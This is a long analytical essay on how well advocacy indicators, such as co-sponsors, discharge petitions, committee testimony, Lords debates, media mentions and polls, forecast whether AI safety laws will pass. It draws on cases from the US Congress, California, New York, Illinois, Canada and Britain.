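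A discharge petition needs fewer names but requires a greater commitment from each member. Once a bill has spent 30 sitting days in committee, members can petition to take it from the committee and bring it to the floor. The petition succeeds when 218 members, a majority of the full House, have signed. The House publishes the names of the members who sign.

Co-sponsoring a bill endorses its contents, while signing a discharge petition is an attempt to force a vote on it. The majority party's leaders usually don't want that vote, and they can punish members who help force it. Many members co-sponsor a bill but won't sign a petition for it. Signing is much riskier than co-sponsoring for a member of the majority, so it is much stronger evidence of support. It also directly helps the bill get a vote.

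The Social Security Fairness Act, which raised pensions for some public workers, shows that a bill can have majority support in the House and still not get a vote. In 2022 it had more than 300 co-sponsors and a place on the Consensus Calendar. The committee then reported it without recommending it, which took it off the calendar, and the House never voted. The next version also gained more than 300 co-sponsors, but this time its supporters used a discharge petition to take the decision away from the leadership. The petition reached 218 signatures in September 2024, and the bill became law the following January.

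Campaigns should also check who the co-sponsors are, because delegates from Washington, DC and the US territories can co-sponsor bills but can't sign discharge petitions or vote on final passage. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues reproduce a Dear Colleague letter that names eight original co-sponsors of a 2009 health care bill. All eight were Democrats, and two were delegates.

The Senate has no equivalent route. Ending debate on a disputed bill there usually takes 60 votes, so having 60 co-sponsors suggests that a bill could pass, but the majority leader still doesn't have to schedule a vote.

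### Three federal AI safety bills

The three bills below contain very different provisions. The table lists each bill's main backers at introduction, and later co-sponsors may have changed the mix of support.

| Bill | What it would do | Senate backers at introduction | House backers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Bernie Sanders (independent) | Greg Casar (Democrat) |
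| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Require developers to submit advanced AI to a federal testing programme | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | None at introduction |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (May 2025) | Protect AI workers who report dangers or lawbreaking | Chuck Grassley (Republican), with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Ted Lieu (Democrat) |

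The ban has the least promising profile. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes its backers as leading progressives, and Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) describes them similarly. Sanders caucuses with the Democrats, so both sponsors were in the minority when they introduced it. By the estimates above, a minority sponsor in the House has about a quarter of the odds of a similar majority sponsor, and even 100 extra co-sponsors would close only a small part of that gap. More progressive co-sponsors would therefore change a forecast very little, while a few Republicans would change it more, particularly if they sat on the committees that handle the bill.

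The bill's broad definition of superintelligence may make co-sponsors hard to find. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Someone who wanted to ban only AI far beyond human abilities might not support that. Common Dreams reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a less demanding bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish safety guidelines for AI agents. Because the guidelines would be voluntary, this bipartisan support is weak evidence of whether either party would accept a ban.

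Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had a sponsor in the majority and one co-sponsor, from the other party. By the measure used in the research, 100% of its co-sponsors came from the other party, but a percentage based on one person means very little. The two senators had also published a joint plan for regulating AI in 2023, so their working together again was unsurprising. Support from a Republican who had previously opposed AI regulation would be much more informative.

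The whistleblower bill looks best on these measures. Grassley belonged to the majority and chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, three of the five original co-sponsors came from the other party, and the House version also had backers from both parties. A chair has most control over bills sent to their own committee, so a forecaster should check where the Senate sent this one. The bill is also the least demanding of the three. It would make it safer for employees to report dangers but would not require companies to test their models or stop building them. Its better prospects are therefore no reason to expect Congress to pass either of the other two.

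News reports are an unreliable source for co-sponsor counts. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called Casar a co-sponsor of Sanders's bill, but a House member cannot co-sponsor a Senate bill. It also said Sanders had introduced the bill that day. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" in its announcement, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that the two men introduced it on 23 September.

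That left 102 days, including the election campaign, before the end of the Congress on 3 January 2027. Sotoudeh and colleagues report that, among bills that passed their first chamber between 2009 and 2019, the median time from introduction to that passage alone was 98 days in the House and 148 in the Senate.

Any of the three bills that has not become law by 3 January will lapse, along with its list of co-sponsors. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but every supporter has to sign again, and some will have retired or lost their seats. A campaign's count could therefore fall from 40 co-sponsors in December to five in February without any loss of support. Comparing each version at the same age, such as 90 days after introduction, would be more useful. Growth would be most encouraging if it included first-time signers from both parties, and if the campaign had not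 simply been pursuing a target for co-sponsors. A new Congress can also change which party has the majority. A Democratic majority would probably improve the chances of Sanders and Casar's bill more than any number of extra Democratic co-sponsors, although a president could still veto it.

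## Testimony, parliamentary debates and media mentions

Testimony, parliamentary debates and media mentions are best read as measures of attention. They show that a committee, chamber or newsroom spent time on a subject but, unlike a signature or co-sponsorship, they don't show that a lawmaker took a side. Most laws get some attention before they pass, but so do many proposals that never become law.

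### Who chooses the witnesses

In Congress, a committee's chair picks most of the witnesses at its hearings, and the minority party usually picks one or two. On a Canadian House of Commons committee, each party submits names, and the clerk invites people from the lists. British select committees tend to ask for written evidence first and then decide whom to hear in person. In all three systems, a few sympathetic members can often get a campaign invited to testify. An invitation is therefore decent evidence that a group has some support on the committee, but weak evidence of what the majority thinks.

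In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), the largest study of congressional testimony, Ban, Park and You collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. They found that some kinds of witness supply more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they choose. A chair who has already decided to push a bill may therefore invite witnesses who will help make the case for it. Testimony could then predict the bill's progress quite well, but only because the chair already supports the bill.

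Their totals average about 1,250 congressional hearings a year over that period, whereas Congress enacted 274 laws in 2023 and 2024 combined. Many hearings have nothing to do with a proposed law, so a low ratio of laws to hearings isn't a failure, but it does mean that one more hearing should barely change a forecast.

Some hearings are mainly for show. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park scored members' statements in 12,820 House hearings on how much they sent a political message instead of seeking information. Members with less power over legislation, such as those in the minority under a unified government, grandstanded more. A dramatic exchange about human extinction might therefore come from a member with little power to legislate on it.

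### Bills, inquiries and recommendations

In a hearing on a bill, unlike a general inquiry, the committee has a text to amend, and the bill usually has a next stage to reach. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, has testified at both. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology* lists his appearance during the House industry committee's study of Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada's first attempt at a general AI law. Witnesses at such hearings can raise quite specific objections. At the next meeting, according to openparliament.ca, one professor said the bill paid too little attention to the curation of data. The bill still died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A year later, Tessari L'Allié testified before a different committee, which was not considering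 a bill.

By that measure the second appearance was a step backwards, though a tally of testimony would have gone up by one each time.

An inquiry can also end in recommendations, which a committee has to agree on. These are harder to get than an invitation to testify, and much of what witnesses say can be left out of them, as an Australian case shows. A Senate committee on AI finished its work in November 2024 with 13 recommendations, the first of them for legislation on high-risk AI, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI*. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an AI safety group, had testified. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* cited Sadler in support of a national AI safety centre, but additional comments represent only the views of the senators who sign them. The Australian Government (2026) published its response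 in March 2026, about 16 months after the report.

Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, even though the committee's report had not recommended Sadler's idea. A missing recommendation therefore does not mean an idea will fail. Testimony can reach officials directly, and governments also take up ideas for reasons unrelated to a committee.

A recent British example of an adopted recommendation came on 14 September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights announced a report calling for a new AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced the bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier. Its 12 members, from both Houses, include at least one other ControlAI supporter, Sir Desmond Swayne. The report, *Human Rights and the Regulation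 of AI* (2026), concentrates on matters such as discrimination, privacy and access to redress.

The committee's report is probably a better sign than the ban bill that Britain will pass some AI law, because a cross-party body adopted the report and the government is expected to reply. I expect most campaigners to find the bill more exciting, but the report is much weaker evidence about whether Britain will pass a ban.

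In the United States, hearings and bills have recently coincided. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the first week of December, when members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, at a series of hearings. That week, legislators also published two proposals, one still a discussion draft, that would let the government block dangerous models. The same change in political mood may have produced both the hearings and the bills, so the hearings didn't necessarily help the bills. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A count of congressional testimony would have missed this demand because it came from the executive.

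### The Canadian hearings

ControlAI reports that its staff have appeared before four Canadian committees: the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications, and the House committees on ethics and on industry. It also says that three of them accepted its written submissions as evidence, which means they put the submissions on the record. Committees routinely do this with relevant material, whether or not they agree with it.

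The ethics committee gave the subject the most time. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025) quotes the motion behind its study, which was to assess AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated". The motion doesn't mention superintelligence. The committee adopted it on 17 September 2025, according to its *Evidence* for 26 January 2026. ControlAI had then been working in Canada for about six weeks, based on figures from lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI probably had little influence on the decision to hold a study, but more on who appeared before the committee.

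The committee's transcripts and the witness lists in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* and its record of the following meeting give these names:

| Date | Witnesses included |
| --- | --- |
| 26 November 2025 | Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Antoine Guilmain (lawyer) |
| 1 December 2025 | Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour (Conjecture, an AI safety company) |
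| 26 January 2026 | Andrea Miotti (ControlAI), Steven Adler (AI researcher), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié (AI Governance and Safety Canada), Etienne Brisson (The Human Line Project) |
| 2 February 2026 | Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre (Future of Life Institute), David Krueger (Université de Montréal), the privacy commissioner |
| 5 February 2026 | Evan Solomon, the AI minister |

This is an impressive number of invitations for a small field, but they were not independent of each other. Alfour mentioned helping to found ControlAI, according to the House of Commons of Canada. The Senate of Canada transcript shows that Leahy, who had previously led Conjecture, was ControlAI's US director by the time he appeared before the transport and communications committee in April. Counting Miotti, at least three of the 11 witnesses from outside government had ties to the campaign at some point. Several of the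 others work on the same risks and are well known to the campaign. Once one committee member wanted to hear this argument, most of the witnesses could have come from a single list of names.

According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript for 1 December, Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, start negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil. These requests are clear enough to check against what Canada did afterwards.

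In April 2026, the ethics committee's chair, John Brassard, blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for keeping it from its work on AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). It is unclear whether the members have agreed on any recommendations since. The industry committee held its last AI meeting on 16 June, and Giuliani (2026), writing for Mines Action Canada, expected its report in the autumn.

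The Senate human rights committee has reported on a study that ran from February to May. The summary in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives most prominence to jobs, discrimination, workplace surveillance and the lack of accountability. The Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity*, from another inquiry, calls for federal leadership to prepare the labour market. Both reports show that senators cared about AI, but the problems they emphasized most were mostly not the ones ControlAI had come to discuss.

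The government released a national AI strategy in early June, and the Canadian Human Rights Commission responded in its *Statement* (2026). Solomon had told the ethics committee in February that the strategy's pillars would be to build, empower and protect, according to the committee's *Evidence*. In July the government consulted the public on how to regulate deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026). None of this resembles Leahy's three requests. The title of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* broadly reflects how critics saw the overall position.

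Another House committee appeared to have more success on a milder subject. In April, it recommended that the government require clear labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). Three months later, the government was asking about deepfakes. It may well have planned to do so anyway, but here adopted recommendations would have been a better guide to its next step than the number of witnesses.

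The hearings could still have helped the campaign indirectly. Several Canadian MPs and senators have signed ControlAI's statement calling for an international ban, and some of them may have heard the testimony. ControlAI could check fairly easily whether the hearings helped by comparing the share of ethics committee members who signed after the hearings with the share among other MPs it had briefed. The committee has only about ten members, so the result would be rough, but better than nothing.

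By December, MPs in Ottawa were "engulfed by studies" of AI, and Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, reported cross-party interest in a permanent committee on the subject. Another hearing is therefore a weaker sign of progress now than it was in November 2025. A permanent committee would be a stronger sign, since its members would have to keep working on AI after media coverage declined.

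### The House of Lords debates

ControlAI also counts two House of Lords debates in January 2026 among its results. Its supporters Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt opened the debates after ControlAI briefed peers.

A backbench peer can get such a debate in two main ways. One is a question for short debate, in which the peer puts a question to the government, others speak within a fixed time, usually an hour or 90 minutes, and a minister replies. Peers get these slots through a ballot or by arrangement with the whips. The other is a motion to take note, which lets the House discuss a subject in neutral terms. Neither is meant to produce a decision, so peers can speak without having to vote for anything, and the government can simply restate its policy.

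The two debates show that at least two peers cared enough to prepare a speech and that a minister had to answer in public. The minister's answer is the most useful part for a forecaster, particularly if it changes from one debate to the next. There was little sign of change by the summer. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of questions on AI legislation from 16 July, shows the minister still defending sector-by-sector regulation. The minister said the government would legislate "where we need to", but offered no AI bill when a peer asked for one directly.

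That exchange is also a rough test of whether the January debates had changed what peers talk about. The ten speakers raised copyright, jobs, schools, autonomous weapons and the workload of regulators. The peer who opened mentioned serious risks in general terms, but nobody mentioned superintelligence or extinction. It was one short session and the most interested peers may have been elsewhere, but if peers had begun to discuss these subjects regularly, someone would probably have raised them.

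In the House of Commons, the Backbench Business Committee gives debate time to MPs who can show that enough colleagues want to take part, so a list of supporters has a practical use there. lgonza and the co-author mention that the committee had approved a debate on the risks of advanced AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. MPs can't vote on a policy there, but they sometimes can in the main chamber. The 2011 motion for a referendum on EU membership came through the same committee, and observers learned far more from the 81 Conservatives who rebelled than they would have from speeches. ControlAI's supporters have not yet had such a vote on superintelligence.

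### How media mentions are counted

Press offices usually search a news database for their organisation's name or a few key phrases and count each matching article as one mention. Someone then has to decide whether to remove duplicates, because a wire agency's story can appear on dozens of local news sites with the same text. A local site in Saskatchewan, for example, carried The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). If that story had quoted a campaign, a search could have counted it as dozens of mentions.

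Andrea reports that ControlAI's work between December 2024 and January 2026 resulted in 18 "media publications" on the risk from superintelligence and 14 videos made with content creators. That is fewer than three items a month, which is low enough to suggest that ControlAI, to its credit, left out many passing mentions. But Andrea's summary doesn't include a breakdown of the 18 by type. According to ControlAI's site, its chief executive has supplied both commentary and opinion articles to outlets such as *TIME* and *The Guardian*. A news story reflects, at least partly, a journalist's own judgement that the subject matters, while an opinion article by the campaign does not.

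Even news stories vary widely in significance. A reporter can get a critical quotation for the last paragraph of a story in five minutes, and readers may soon forget it. An investigation such as Sludge's into the trips that congressional aides took to AI companies requires weeks of work on travel records, may embarrass powerful people, and can lead other reporters to follow up. Yet each adds one to a count of media mentions. If a campaign went from 18 quotations one year to 12 quotations and three investigations the next, its count would fall from 18 to 15 even though its coverage had arguably become much better.

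A count of media mentions also leaves out what each story reported. A press officer could count Stan's report on ControlAI's September letter as a success, but a forecaster would learn from it mainly about the government's refusal.

The main figure given for the videos is the creators' combined audience of more than 20 million subscribers, which measures potential viewers. Many subscribers skip any given video, and someone who follows three of the channels is counted three times. Subscribers are also spread across many countries, so only a fraction live in any particular lawmaker's constituency. Views would be a better measure, and the number of viewers who then wrote to a lawmaker would be better still. ControlAI may already be able to measure this, since it has online tools for contacting lawmakers.

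A fairer media indicator would be the share of AI stories, randomly sampled from a fixed set of outlets, that discuss extinction or a ban as a main subject. The campaign could not raise that share just by placing more articles of its own, and the share would show whether coverage of the subject was growing relative to coverage of data centres, jobs and other AI topics.

### Whether coverage moves policy

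The best experiment on the effects of news coverage is *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to let them influence when stories ran. Small groups of these outlets agreed to publish articles on a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose which one the articles would run in. This randomization let them attribute the difference in discussion between the two weeks to the articles.

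Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 13,166 over the week, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume, or an increase of around 9% across the seven days. This is a large effect for a few small outlets, and it supports campaigners' view that a handful of articles can prompt public discussion.

The experiment measured public discussion and didn't track lawmakers, so it doesn't show that a 9% rise in posts makes a bill more likely to pass. It also tested several outlets publishing together on subjects that people already argued about. A single article about superintelligence in early 2025 might have had much less effect.

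Research on politicians finds a similar gap between what they discuss and what they enact. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviewed earlier studies that seemed to contradict each other, partly because they had measured different things. Media coverage tends to influence symbolic agendas, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, more than substantial ones, such as laws and budgets. An MP can write a question in a few minutes, but a law takes months of officials' time and competes with plans the government made before the story broke. In Belgium from 1993 to 2000, the news likewise affected what parliament discussed more than what the government did (Walgrave, Soroka and Nuytemans, 2008).

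Who responds to media coverage also matters. *Do the Media Set the Parliamentary Agenda?* (Vliegenthart et al., 2016) compared seven European countries, including Britain, and found that opposition parties responded more to the media in countries where one party governs alone. In Britain, a burst of coverage may therefore lead mainly to questions from opposition MPs, who don't control the parliamentary timetable. A campaign could easily report the coverage and the questions as separate signs of progress when the coverage prompted the questions.

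In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". The Canadian Press reported that by the next day Solomon, a Canadian minister, had said that the government was following the situation closely and that solutions existed. A week later, the agency's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) described a heated global debate. The coverage drew a statement from a minister within about a day, which is more than most briefings achieve, but a statement like that commits the government to very little.

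Coverage could still have a larger effect in unusual cases. It may speed up a law that ministers already favour, as public anger did with upskirting. It could also matter more for a new subject, where few politicians have settled views. The studies above mostly average over familiar issues, so they provide little evidence about either case.

### Opinion polls

Polls measure public attention, and concern about AI is now widespread in the United States. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But someone can be concerned about AI when a pollster brings it up and still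 vote on prices or health care. To measure priority, pollsters have to ask people to rank AI against other issues, or whether they would abandon a candidate over it. Evidence from the November midterms was mixed. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), but those measures raised the issue directly, and people can dislike a data centre because of their electricity bill. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside such measures and some local races. A politician who saw only the 73% would overestimate the electoral risk of ignoring superintelligence. If candidates in close races spent their own advertising money on the issue, that would be one sign that the risk was growing.

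## What the indicators showed before AI laws passed or failed

Since 2024, several proposals to regulate the most capable AI models have become law or failed, so we can look back at what the indicators showed beforehand. Four are state bills that passed both houses, two in California and one each in New York and Illinois. Another is a federal attempt, opposed by AI safety groups, to bar state AI laws. The last is the British government's promise of binding rules, which has not yet produced a bill.

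A donor who funds a campaign for a year needs a forecast about a year ahead. The comparison therefore starts with what an outsider could see six to twelve months before each bill passed or failed, and covers later indicators separately.

### California's veto and second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or comparable damage.

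Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Six months earlier, a forecaster would have known the bill's sponsor and text but little else, because neither house had voted on it and Newsom had not taken a public position.

Most of the indicators then improved. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and in August both houses approved an amended version by about three to one. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, as did Elon Musk, and the national press covered it for weeks. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic said only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In May, Newsom had warned against over-regulating AI, and twelve days before the veto he said at a technology conference that the bill could have a chilling effect.

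Newsom signs roughly 85% of the bills that reach him, so a forecaster who knew only the votes would have expected SB 1047 to become law. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not done so in more than 40 years. A forecaster should therefore have given the governor's remarks much more weight than another ten votes in the Assembly.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He also asked a group of academics to advise on better rules. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly opposed the bill.

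Wiener tried again with SB 53 in January 2025. At the end of March, six months before Newsom's decision, the bill covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and neither house had voted on it. By most of the usual indicators, it looked weaker than SB 1047 had just before its veto. However, Newsom's advisers had published a draft report on 18 March that favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener added disclosure rules in July, after the final report, and Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

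The law requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the law the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. It doesn't require audits, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025), a Future of Life Institute statement, called the law a landmark and cited more than 70% voter support for government safety standards, but polls had also found majority support for SB 1047.

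These two bills come closest in the group to a controlled comparison, because they had the same sponsor, the same governor and mostly the same legislators. The main differences were the bills' content and the governor's attitude, and the content probably explains much of his attitude. Federal politics had also changed by 2025, and Newsom may have wanted to show that California could act while Congress did not.

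### New York's law before and after the governor's changes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, is the only one of the four state bills that had passed both houses six months before its result. It passed on 12 June 2025 but reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). For nearly six months, every legislative indicator was as good as it could be, but nobody outside the governor's office could be sure what Hochul would accept.

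Hochul wanted a different bill and opened negotiations with a text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. They settled on chapter amendments, a New York practice in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

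Cooley compares the original with the amended version that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed annual independent audits, whistleblower protections, and a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, instead of those that spend heavily on computing. City & State New York points out that many advanced developers have a lot of investment but little revenue, so some may no longer be covered.

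The sponsors did keep some provisions that go further than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules. Bores said the result proved SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling.

A forecaster who relied on the favourable votes in June 2025 would have been right to predict that New York would enact a law on frontier AI, but wrong to predict that the state would make developers undergo compulsory audits. AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the Senate vote on the weaker text as 58 to 1. The Senate had already passed the stronger bill, yet it accepted the weaker one almost unanimously, so the size of a majority is a poor guide to how much of a bill will survive.

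### Illinois and the return of audits

Most of the indicators a campaign would have counted for Illinois's SB 315 appeared in the three months before Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. In April, an OpenAI representative testified that the company was open to states taking a coordinated lead (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). On 20 May, the industry group TechNet told a committee that the audit requirement would force private auditors to make highly subjective judgements. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five senators voted against it.

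The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously (110 to 0, according to Tech Jack Solutions) a week after TechNet's testimony. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it. After that, very little uncertainty remained.

Six to twelve months before the signing, the best evidence that the Illinois bill would become law came from other states. California had enacted SB 53, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Dougherty describes the Illinois bill as modelled on those two laws, which gave its sponsors tested language and gave companies a reason to accept similar rules in a third state. Counting a campaign's meetings or signatures in Illinois would not have revealed this. But other states could have copied the same laws and have not, and a fair test of this indicator would have to include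 them.

Illinois also enacted the annual audits that Newsom had vetoed and Hochul had removed, doing so 21 months after the veto of SB 1047. An evaluator who judged the effort to make audits compulsory in late 2024 would have recorded a failure, but allowing two years would have captured the success in a different state.

The required audits check only whether a company has followed its own published framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could pass such an audit and still release something risky. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

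In September, the sponsors of all three state laws went much further than those laws, urging AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down, under independent verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

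A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. AI safety groups had campaigned against it, so its removal was a success for them.

Six months before that vote, the provision was not in any bill, so there were no indicators of how it would fare. They then appeared within weeks. Forty state attorneys general, about 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress in opposition. The governors' letter was probably the most informative, because it showed Republican senators that leaders of their own party objected. The White House favoured the provision and still lost. This is the only case in the group where the executive's position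 predicted the wrong outcome. The Senate could drop part of a bill without the president's agreement.

The 99 to 1 margin exaggerates how firmly senators opposed the idea. Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Supporters have little reason to go on record for a measure that is clearly going to lose. The idea came back within months, so a forecaster who read the vote as lasting opposition would have been wrong.

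Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) recounts the next attempts. Supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, and Congress dropped it again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

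In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Its bipartisan sponsorship would therefore have been a good sign for a campaign seeking audits but a bad one for a campaign against pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

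Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Less than two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing one specific provision, the freeze. The signers included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, an unusually even split.

Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But on 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The new House meets in January. The legislators' letter, the election or both may have contributed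 to this change, but the order of events doesn't show which.

As of early December, Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws generally. The executive order counts as policy because it binds federal agencies, but it doesn't repeal any state law. A March 2026 White House framework only makes recommendations to Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws.

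Opponents of state AI laws have had some success without a federal statute, though. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. A campaign that counted only votes in Congress would have missed that loss. However, Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, so legislators might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

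Most proposals in Congress fail anyway, so blocking pre-emption several times is weaker evidence of influence than winning the same number of new laws would be.

### Britain since the 2024 promise

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech later that month, which set out the government's planned laws, said ministers would seek suitable legislation but did not name an AI bill. No such bill has followed in the 29 months since the election.

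Britain had many indicators of advocacy progress in the first half of 2026, including ControlAI's growing list of supporters and the two January debates in the House of Lords. When Britain was about to change prime minister, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for the likely successor. In July a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill". One peer objected that the AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to work with it.

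The government gave a clearer answer in September, when it refused to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, Figueiredo reported. The letter that followed, from more than 70 MPs and peers, also asked for an international agreement, according to Stan.

The government has since moved towards seeking such an agreement. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that it would act as an "honest broker" for global standards on frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). But on 22 September, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control.

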